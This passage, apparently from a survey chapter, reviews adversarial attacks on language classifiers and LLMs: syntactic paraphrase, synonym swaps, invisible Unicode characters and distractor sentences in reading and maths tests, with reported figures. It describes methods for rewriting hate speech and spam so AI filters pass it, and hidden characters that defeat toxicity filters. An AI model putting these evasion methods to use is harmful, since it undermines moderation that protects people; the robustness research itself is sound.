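Counting changed words makes even less sense when an attacker rephrases a sentence. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" and "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" differ at almost every word position but mean the same thing. A film-review classifier labelled the first correctly but misclassified the second.

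Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, produced this pair with a network that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical pattern. They trained it on more than 50 million paraphrase pairs, made by machine-translating the Czech side of a Czech–English collection into English and pairing each translation with the existing English sentence. A parser labelled the grammatical structure of each sentence, so the network could learn to turn one structure into another. The attacker supplies only the top of the structure, such as "prepositional phrase, comma, noun phrase, verb phrase". One network fills in the rest and a second writes the sentence.

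The researchers tried ten patterns on each sentence and counted the classifier as fooled if any of the paraphrases changed a correct label. This happened for 41.8% of film-review sentences, compared with 20.2% for ordinary back-translation, which mostly swaps words. The method generates paraphrases without using the classifier, so these failures don't come from a search for its weak points. But people gave the original label to only 77% of a sample of the successful paraphrases. When a pattern doesn't suit a sentence, the network drops part of the sentence's content.

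In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for rewrites that cause errors across many inputs. They paraphrased sentences by translating them into Portuguese and French and back, and kept the paraphrases that changed a model's answer. From these they derived general replacement rules, favouring rules that preserved meaning, caused many errors and did not duplicate one another.

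| Model | Rule | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | "?" becomes "??" | 3% |
| Questions about a picture | "color" becomes "colour" | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | "film" becomes "movie" | 1% |
| Film reviews | "is" becomes "was" | 4% |

Adding a second question mark to "How long is the Rhine?" changed the first model's answer from 1,230 km to "more than 1,050,000". Each rule affects few inputs, but anyone can apply it without access to the model, and people write this way without intending an attack.

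Experts still had to check whether the program's proposed rules preserved meaning. They accepted about 17 of 20 rules for film reviews, but fewer than nine of 20 for questions about pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues then applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained the models. On questions about pictures, errors caused by the rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, with no significant loss of accuracy elsewhere. This worked far better than training on the genetic attack's reviews, but the test was easier because the same few rules appeared in training and testing.

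Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, brought back the norm by measuring it somewhere else. They trained one network, I, to turn a sentence into a list of 100 numbers and another, G, to turn such a list into a sentence. The attacker then solves

minimise ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

As in image attacks, the goal is to find the smallest change that alters the classifier's label, but here distance is measured between the lists of numbers that represent sentences, not between the sentences themselves. The attack samples random points around I(x), the list for the original sentence x, converts each point into a sentence and tries it on the classifier, widening the search until a label changes. Because every point produces a sentence, the attacker doesn't have to look for the nearest real word.

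The average distance to a label change was 0.12 for an entailment model with 62% accuracy and 0.26 for one with 89% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest using this distance to compare models without labelled data. But the attack could change a sentence's meaning a lot. To fool the better model, it turned "The man is walking his dog" into "A man is winning a race". In the premise, the man was grilling, so "contradicts" was arguably still the correct label. In a small study, people judged that 58% of the sentences made for a model of this type were similar to the originals. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, as FGSM does, that small moves keep the correct label. Ribeiro and colleagues objected that nearby points are not guaranteed to have the same meaning.

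### Word substitution against newer models

Much of the recent work still attacks older classifiers. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm that chooses words to fit the surrounding context. The attack cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 84% to 20% by changing about 21% of the words, or roughly four in a 20-word review. On news stories, accuracy fell only from 95% to 73%. All the attacks compared in the paper sometimes replaced names with similar ones, such as Melbourne with another Australian city, which would leave a news story in the same category but make it false.

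Other attacks need less access to the model. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker sees only the final label and can make few queries. The attack replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then looks for a version closer to the original. It tracks which positions have mattered so far and tests mainly promising candidates. The paper reports that it beat earlier attacks of this kind on six models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4o. *SEP-Attack* (2026) relies on transfer and reports better results than earlier transfer attacks against Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5.

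How an attacker chooses the changes seems to matter a great deal against large language models. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as a filter for harmful messages. An existing method, PromptAttack, has a language model add typos, swap in synonyms or paraphrase the text, without regard to why the filter flagged it. In the researchers' own method, one language model explains the filter's decision, a second turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the message. These steps are repeated up to eight times, using the filter's latest answer each time. In a simpler version, the model that rewrites the message also does the analysis.

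| Message type | PromptAttack | Guided rewriting, simpler version | Guided rewriting, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 1% | 25% | 52% |
| Other spam | 0% | 44% | 47% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 92% | 97% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| False political statements | 1% | 63% | 65% |

These success rates depend on a language model's judgement of whether each rewrite is similar enough to the original. If a rewrite removes the abuse from a hateful message, the filter should let it through. This kind of check failed in Sultana and colleagues' tests with Llama-3-70B, which rated many of the simpler version's rewrites as highly similar to the original message even though they were short fragments of it.

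Newer models also lose accuracy when the rewording isn't chosen to cause errors. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses a language model to reword test questions with synonyms to measure how much benchmark scores depend on wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that word-level changes lowered the performance of Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as that of open-weight models, although Claude's average score was higher.

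## Whether people accept the altered texts

No single number limits changes to text the way the norm bound ε limits changes to images, so researchers used several substitutes, often more than one at a time.

| Substitute | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edit count | How many characters or words changed | One word can reverse the meaning |
| Embedding distance | Whether the old and new words, or sentences, have similar vectors | Opposites can have similar vectors |
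| Grammar check | Whether the edit introduces an error | A grammatical sentence can mean something else |
| Language-model score | How probable the words are in context | So can a probable one |
| Human label agreement | Whether people still give the original label | Changes in meaning that don't affect the label |

Most attacks rely on the automatic checks because asking people is slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out. But some of these checks are neural networks, so an attack can fool them too. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) evaluates the checks by attacking them.

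Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sorted the requirements for altered texts into four kinds: meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, and whether a reader would suspect an alteration. They altered a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", to show how a text can meet some of these requirements and fail others.

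| Altered line | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | Grammar, and only one word changed | Meaning |
| Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | Meaning, and only one letter added | Grammar |
| Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | A reader can still work out the meaning | Too many changed characters |
| Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | Meaning and grammar | Shakespeare never used "gonna", so a reader may suspect a change |

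A limit of one changed word would allow "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" and rule out "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?", although only the second keeps the meaning of Shakespeare's line. Changes that keep the meaning can still change the correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label if the classifier's task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English.

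### Stricter rules, fewer successes

Morris and colleagues audited two attacks that replace words with synonyms: the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, and TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019. TextFooler ranks words by their importance to the classifier's decision and replaces them one after another.

Earlier studies had often asked people how similar the original and altered texts were. Morris and colleagues objected that two texts can seem similar because they differ by only a few words, even when their meanings differ. They instead asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

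A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, as when TextFooler turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick". When judges saw a mix of real sentences and ones altered by TextFooler, they told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

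The researchers then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its rules for acceptable edits. Based on human ratings, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement, up from 0.5, and at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. They also rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. The table shows how often each version fooled BERT and how well people thought it preserved meaning.

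| Task | Success, original rules | Success, strict rules | Meaning, original rules | Meaning, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

Dropping the word-similarity rule had the largest effect, raising the attack's success rate on short film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%. Dropping the sentence-similarity rule raised it to 28.7%, and dropping the grammar check raised it to only 11.6%. With all the rules in place, judges could still pick out altered sentences 58.8% of the time.

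Morris and colleagues concluded that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. The low success rates in the table are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they measure how often this attack found an example that passed the filter, and a strict threshold also rejects good edits. A better filter might let more valid ones through. One edit that did pass changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which made BERT label the review positive.

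The audit also found that TextFooler's apparent advantage over the genetic search came from accepting worse substitutes. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic search. When both attacks followed the same rules, the genetic search did slightly better on short film reviews. Its success rate was 95.0% under loose rules and 12.0% under strict ones, compared with 91.1% and 10.6% for TextFooler, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

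### People as attackers

People who understand the text might do better under strict rules than an algorithm that rarely succeeds. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 online workers to attack RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT that the researchers had trained to classify film reviews. The workers could replace words but not add or remove any. After each change they saw the model's new prediction, and the interface highlighted the words that affected it most.

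The workers fooled the model on 86% of reviews when they could make any replacements they liked, but on only 48.8% of 170 reviews when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. Researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the workers.

A separate group of people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the altered reviews. The table compares the workers with four algorithms on the same 170 reviews. BAE uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the context, and the HowNet attack is the one by Zang and colleagues. The last column covers only successful attacks that kept the sentiment.

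| Attacker | Fooled the model | Successful attacks that kept the sentiment | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| HowNet attack | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The workers often changed the sentiment even though they were instructed not to, and their successful examples were not significantly more natural than the algorithms'. The workers needed far fewer queries, but this count excludes the queries the interface used to highlight important words.

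TextFooler does much better here than in the audit by Morris and colleagues because Mozes and colleagues checked only whether a review was still positive or negative, while Morris and colleagues checked whether it kept its meaning. In one negative review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". RoBERTa wrongly switched its label to "positive", but readers gave the altered review the most negative rating possible. The new word reverses the meaning of the phrase, but the rest of the review makes the writer's opinion clear.

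### How suspicious a text looks

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) replaced imperceptibility with the question of whether a single text looks as if a computer has altered it. Readers answered on a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The researchers collected 3,715 ratings of film reviews, some original and some altered by one of four attacks.

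| Text | Average suspicion |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 |
| Misspellings, using the attack by Pruthi and colleagues | 2.55 |
| BAE | 2.68 |

The differences between the originals and the texts produced by the two least suspicious attacks narrowly missed statistical significance. Overall, readers gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals.

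These ratings depend on what readers expect. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told readers, truthfully, that most of the texts were altered. The average rating for original texts rose to 2.42, the same as the average for altered texts in the main survey. A fixed limit on suspicion would therefore be stricter in one study than in another.

How suspicious readers were of a text had almost no correlation with 11 automatic measures of its similarity to the original. The strongest correlation was −0.14, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. Disagreement between readers probably weakened the correlations, since all three readers agreed on only 43 of the 315 texts that received three ratings. But readers who never see the original also cannot judge how much the text has changed.

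Tonni and colleagues trained a model to predict suspicion, and its predictions correlated at 0.515 with the readers' ratings. They then added a cap on predicted suspicion to TextFooler's rules and tested it on 23 texts for which the ordinary attack had produced especially suspicious results. Readers judged the new version more human in 18 cases, and the average rating fell from 2.61 to 2.26. The cap can guide an attack's search, as ε does for images, but the test was small and used selected texts.

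### Changes that no reader can see

Morris and colleagues wrote that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. That is true of what appears on a screen, but a computer stores text as a series of numeric codes, and different codes can produce the same display. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used this to build attacks from four kinds of change:

- **Invisible characters** take up no space on the screen.
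- **Look-alike letters** come from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a".
- **Reordering codes**, which exist so that writers can mix English with languages such as Arabic, make characters appear in a different order from the stored one.
- **Deletion codes** remove a character from the display but leave it in the stored text.

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) attacked models with visually similar characters, which affected people only mildly or not at all. Boucher and colleagues later aimed for changes that were invisible or that an ordinary reader would overlook.

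A model processes the stored character codes, so it receives unfamiliar characters or broken words where a person sees ordinary text. Hidden changes to "You are a coward and a fool" lowered a classifier's toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%.

Boucher and colleagues tested eight models, three of them commercial services, allowing up to five hidden changes. They searched for effective changes using only the models' outputs. Every model was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change. Invisible characters had no effect on some models, probably because the software discarded them or the models had seen them in training. With five changes, the attack made an entailment model give a chosen answer up to 80% of the time. Without changes, the rate was about 33%, because the attacker targeted each of the three possible answers in turn and one of them was already correct.

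The edit budget in these experiments is unrelated to what people notice, because a thousand invisible characters look the same as none. The title of *Bad Characters* contains a thousand of them. With ten hidden changes, the attacks were about as effective against the entailment model as visible attacks such as TextBugger.

One defence turns the text into an image and reads it back with character-recognition software, so the model gets what a person would see. In a translation test, this blocked all attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used look-alike letters. It also lowered the system's translation score on unaltered text by 6.2%.

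These attacks also work outside the laboratory. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible characters and look-alike letters stayed intact when sent as phone messages and looked the same on Android and iOS.

### Whether an attacker needs to hide

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that the rules for an attack should follow from what a real attacker wants. They distinguished five cases. An attacker may have to make a change nobody can detect, keep the content of a given input, produce something that looks genuine, or deliver a particular kind of content, or may face no restriction. They had found no convincing example of only the first case.

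Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter. Viewers will notice, but they won't complain because they want to see the match. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer, but say that an attacker who can't manage one would settle for a visible change.

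Many attacks on text fit this argument, including the misspelled insults that got past Perspective. Tonni and colleagues point to other cases, such as phishing emails and fake reviews, which have to get past a filter and then convince a reader. These need to look genuine, but they don't need to match an original that the reader has never seen.

Boucher and colleagues suggest a case where invisible changes would be more useful. A company could add hidden characters to its financial filings so that the search engines analysts rely on would miss the bad news. Misspelling the important words might also defeat the search, but anyone who read the filing would notice.

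*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* states that adversarial examples have to be imperceptible. A 2019 survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, supports this requirement on the grounds that an edit defeats the purpose of the attack if it also changes the correct answer. The survey accepts visible errors in spelling and grammar only when the goal is to train a more robust model.

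The survey's objection is sound, but it is a reason to check that an editKeeps the correct answer the same, rather than to require that the edit be invisible. Gilmer and colleagues' rules already cover much of this, since a spammer gains nothing from a message that no longer advertises the product. In practice, checking a visible edit takes a person or an unreliable automatic measure, whereas a change that nobody can see normally leaves the correct answer as it was.

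Even an invisible change can leave the correct answer open to dispute. In one example from Boucher and colleagues, the screen shows an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits are 4321, and a translation system outputs 4321. The system translated the stored text correctly, so its output is wrong only if the correct answer depends on what a person sees.

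## Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

An attacker who rewords a text has to make sure the correct answer stays the same. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, made this easier by adding a sentence and leaving the original text unchanged. Readers can see the added sentence, and the attack is not meant to be imperceptible, so it has no norm budget.

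Jia and Liang attacked systems built for SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. When asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading system called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the paragraph about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

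SQuAD scores answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision is the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the system gave:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If the system answers "quarterback John Elway", its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. "Jeff Dean" scores 0. Researchers average the scores over all questions and usually multiply by 100.

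### What counts as a valid attack

Jia and Liang define an adversary as a function that turns one example into another:

A(p, q, a) = (p′, q′, a′)

Here p is the paragraph, q the question and a the correct answer. The adversary may also use the model it attacks. A person must judge a′ to be the correct answer to q′ given p′, and the new example (p′, q′, a′) must be "close" to the original in some sense, though Jia and Liang do not quantify closeness.

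Their own attacks all produce examples of the form (p + s, q, a), where s is new text at the end of the paragraph. This resembles x + δ, but the plus sign here means concatenation. The paragraph still contains the evidence for the correct answer, so the example is valid as long as s does not contradict that answer. They put s at the end because a paragraph's first sentence usually introduces its topic, and a sentence in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

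### Turning a question into a distractor

The main attack, AddSent, builds a distractor sentence from the question in four steps. The paper's example question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms, and names and numbers with nearby words in a table of word vectors. The example becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
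2. **Invent an answer.** The program sorts the correct answer into one of 26 types and looks up a fixed fake answer for that type. Here it is "Central Park".
3. **Write a statement.** About 50 hand-written grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Repair and filter.** Five online workers each correct the sentence independently. Three others then remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

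Step 1 keeps the sentence from contradicting the answer, since a fact about NBC's foreign distribution doesn't answer a question about ABC's domestic distribution. AddSent relies on the antonyms and near neighbours, such as ABC and NBC, that synonym-replacement attacks have to screen out.

AddSent tries each remaining sentence on the model, up to five per question, and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks one of the sentences at random, so it needs no access to the model, not even queries.

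AddAny also drops the requirement that the added text be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them in random order. For each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, then keeps the word that lowers the model's expected F1 the most. Expected F1 is the average F1 score of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The search can therefore make progress by lowering the correct answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.6, even if the model still chooses the same answer. It makes up to six passes and can take thousands of queries per question. The result is usually gibberish full of words from the question. AddCommon runs the same search but doesn't add the question's words to the candidates.

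### How far scores fell

Jia and Liang developed the attacks on single-network and ensemble versions of two designs, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. The table shows average F1 on 1,000 questions.

| Attack | What it needs from the model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | A few answers | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Probabilities, many queries | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Probabilities, many queries | 6.7 |

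They then ran AddSent on twelve more published systems. Across all sixteen, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the most robust system scored only 46.6.

AddAny lowered scores the most, but mostly for the model it had searched against. The single Match-LSTM network scored 58.4 on word strings made for the single BiDAF network, compared with 7.6 on strings made for Match-LSTM itself. AddSent's sentences transferred much better: Match-LSTM scored 32.7 on those made for BiDAF and 27.3 on those made for itself, which suggests that the systems shared a weakness.

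Jia and Liang also gave the questions to people, taking a majority vote of three online workers for each version. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent, but only to 89.2 under AddOneSent. The AddOneSent figure is fairer because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a question, and people make occasional mistakes. If each group of workers had a 5% chance of a careless error, the chance of at least one error among five groups would be 23%, even if all five saw the same unaltered paragraph.

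Under AddOneSent, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen systems lost about 29 on average. When AddSent turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the four main systems took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

The researchers manually checked 100 of AddSent's successful attacks on the BiDAF ensemble. In one, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the added sentence contradicted the correct answer. They found no contradictions in 100 of AddAny's successful attacks, but did not test people on AddAny.

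### Which questions survived

BiDAF did better when the question repeated the paragraph's wording. Among questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly under AddSent, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong.

The ensemble also resisted the attack more often when questions were short. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, which can make a short distractor look unrelated to the question, while a long one still shares many words with it.

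Both patterns suggest that the systems looked for the sentence most similar to the question. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, although the term is awkward because the systems' answers do change.

### Training that taught a shortcut

To test whether training would help, Jia and Liang added a raw distractor from steps 1 to 3 to each training example and retrained BiDAF. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, with almost no loss on unaltered paragraphs. They then changed the attack slightly by using different fake answers ("Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for people) and putting the distractor at the start of the paragraph. The retrained system's F1 was 39.2, barely above the original's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

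Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, confirmed this and fixed much of it. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts each training distractor at a random place in the paragraph. It also draws the fake answer at random from all SQuAD answers of the same type, so that "Chicago" no longer stands in for every location. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF, with distractors in 20% of the training examples, and measured its F1:

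| Training data | No attack | AddSent | Distractor at start | Distractor anywhere | At start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Changing the position of the distractors between training and testing lowered scores more than changing the fake answers did. A model trained with distractors only at the start of the passage scored 79.8 when tested with them at the start and 60.2 when tested with them at the end. When a model was trained with distractors in random positions but with a fixed set of fake answers, testing it on new fake answers lowered its score by less than four points.

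Wang and Bansal trace the original weakness to SQuAD. Most answers are in sentences that resemble the question, so training rarely penalizes a system for picking the most similar sentence. Word vectors also represent antonyms poorly. They therefore gave the model explicit information about which words in the question had a synonym or antonym in the paragraph, and vice versa. Combined with AddSentDiverse training, this raised F1 under AddSent to 78.9 and nearly restored the score on unaltered paragraphs. Without that training it hardly helped, because the model had too few examples to learn when an antonym matters.

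About a third of the remaining errors came from the distractor, and most of the others were on questions the model also got wrong without one. Every test used distractors built by AddSent's method, so the results don't show how the model would handle other kinds of irrelevant sentences.

### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

Language models can answer questions without training on a particular dataset, so they have less opportunity to learn its shortcuts. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested whether one added sentence would still mislead them. The researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence just before the question in 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and checked by hand that the sentences did not change the correct answers.

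In one problem, Maria uses one $8 bar of soap every two months, so a year's supply costs $48. After the researchers added a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model answered $96.

The table shows this model's accuracy on 4,000 altered problems, about 40 for each original. The last column counts an original problem as solved only if the model got every altered version right. This is much harsher than AddSent, which uses the model's worst result out of five.

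| Method | No added sentence | Average with a sentence | Right with every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 95% | 72.4% | 6% |
| With an instruction to ignore irrelevant information | – | 77.8% | 15% |
| With a majority vote over 20 answers | 96% | 88.1% | 30% |

As in reading comprehension, distracting sentences lowered accuracy more when they were similar to the original text. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 63.1% when the distracting sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was not. Sentences that mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem also lowered accuracy more than sentences about strangers.

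In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) wrote distractors that seem more relevant to the calculation. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is still 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on problems with these distractors was lower than on ordinary GSM8K problems by 65.7 percentage points for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, 32.0 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview.

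Showing Llama 3 8B eight solved versions of the same problem without the distractor raised its accuracy only from 18.6% to 19.6%. But it raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a weaker model on ordinary problems, from 16.2% to 62.5%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

### Whether the added sentence is irrelevant

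That conclusion depends on Jia and Liang's rule that a distractor must not change the correct answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release their altered problems, so others cannot check them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 re-test, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 similar distractors. On these, GPT-4o and two newer Claude models lost about as much accuracy as Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported.

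They then used another model, GPT-5.5, to check which distractors were truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One rejected sentence said a review had changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which plausibly changes his points total. On the problems whose distractors passed, accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

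This is good evidence that ambiguous problems inflated the drop, but it doesn't show that they caused all of it. The two models used as auditors often disagreed, approving 12% and 36% of the distractors. A language model may also reject sentences that tend to mislead language models, even when people would find them harmless. Giving the altered problems to people, as Jia and Liang did, would help settle this.

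In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*, Qu and Gomes (2026) made their own version of the dataset. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed distracting sentences, and the researchers selected by hand ones that did not affect the answer. They studied where these sentences mislead Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers.

For each problem the model got wrong, the researchers also had a version it got right, with a harmless sentence containing the same numbers. They copied the model's internal representation of the harmless version into its processing of the misleading one, one layer at a time. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the probability of the correct answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Other experiments indicated that, between these layers, the model determines which operations to perform, and that it brings in the numbers later, at layer 40. The distractor therefore seems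 to make the model set up the wrong calculation, for example by including an extra subtraction.

Qu and Gomes also found 134 attention heads (components that pass information between parts of the text) that worked against using the distractor. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen heads. The heads do more than filter distractions, since switching them off made the model fail on 53% of the ordinary problems it had previously solved.

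### Distractors that work on any question

AddSent needs a new sentence for each question, whereas *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) tested phrases that an attacker could attach to any question. The model it attacked answers questions about tables by choosing operations such as "next" or "min". Certain words strongly influence that choice, and four meaningless phrases containing them cut the model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Phrases made from words with little influence cut it only to 27.1%.

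Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for distracting sentences that work on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Attacking these models directly is slow, so they searched for distractors using DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, and tested the successful ones on DeepSeek R1, where about 20% also worked. When people checked the altered problems that R1 got wrong, only 60% had kept their original meaning.

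From these, the researchers chose three sentences that could be added to any problem: a piece of financial advice, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. They added each to 225 maths problems. The table shows how many times more often the models made errors on the altered problems than on the originals.

| Model | Financial advice | Cat fact | Suggested answer | Any of the three |
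|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Smaller model trained on R1's outputs | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

According to the abstract, the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but the table shows no effect on R1 and a small one on the other model. The suggested answer worked best on R1, but a reader might take it as a hint, so it is not really irrelevant.

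The last column has the same problem as the human scores under AddSent. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% when an error on any of the three sentences counted. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt, three independent attempts at the unaltered problem would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The results for individual sentences are therefore better evidence of an effect.

The sentences also made answers longer, which costs money even when the answer is right. R1's response was more than twice its original length in 16.2% of cases, and o1's in 9.9%.

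### Distractors in longer inputs

Reasoning models still lose accuracy when the distractor resembles the problem. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on maths problems in Bangla. Distractors lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by 14 to 20 percentage points. Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step lost up to 41 points, but used about a fifth as many tokens.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added longer distractors to eleven existing tests of reading, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Some distractors were random documents or chat histories, and others were passages that a language model had written to resemble the question. The table shows scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. MuSiQue is a reading test whose questions require combining several facts, and AIME is a maths competition.

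| Added text | Average of all tests | MuSiQue | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Random document | 70.8 | 85.0 | 81.3 |
| Random chat history | 62.5 | 84.9 | 83.3 |
| Passage resembling the question | 48.0 | 37.4 | 83.2 |

On MuSiQue, unrelated text did little harm, but passages that resembled the question cut the score by more than half, much as AddSent did to reading systems in 2017. However, Lee and colleagues describe filtering out passages that would help a model, which would not necessarily remove passages that contradict the correct answer. Some of the lost points may come from passages that made another answer reasonable.

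With distractors present, the models' accuracy fell as their reasoning grew longer. Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which averaged 24.6 with passages resembling the question. A prompting method barely changed the average, at 25.0, and training the model to imitate example answers lowered it to 16.7. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the average to 31.5, and also rewarding the model for identifying the useful information in its reasoning raised it to 33.4.

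## Oversensitivity and overstability as opposite failures

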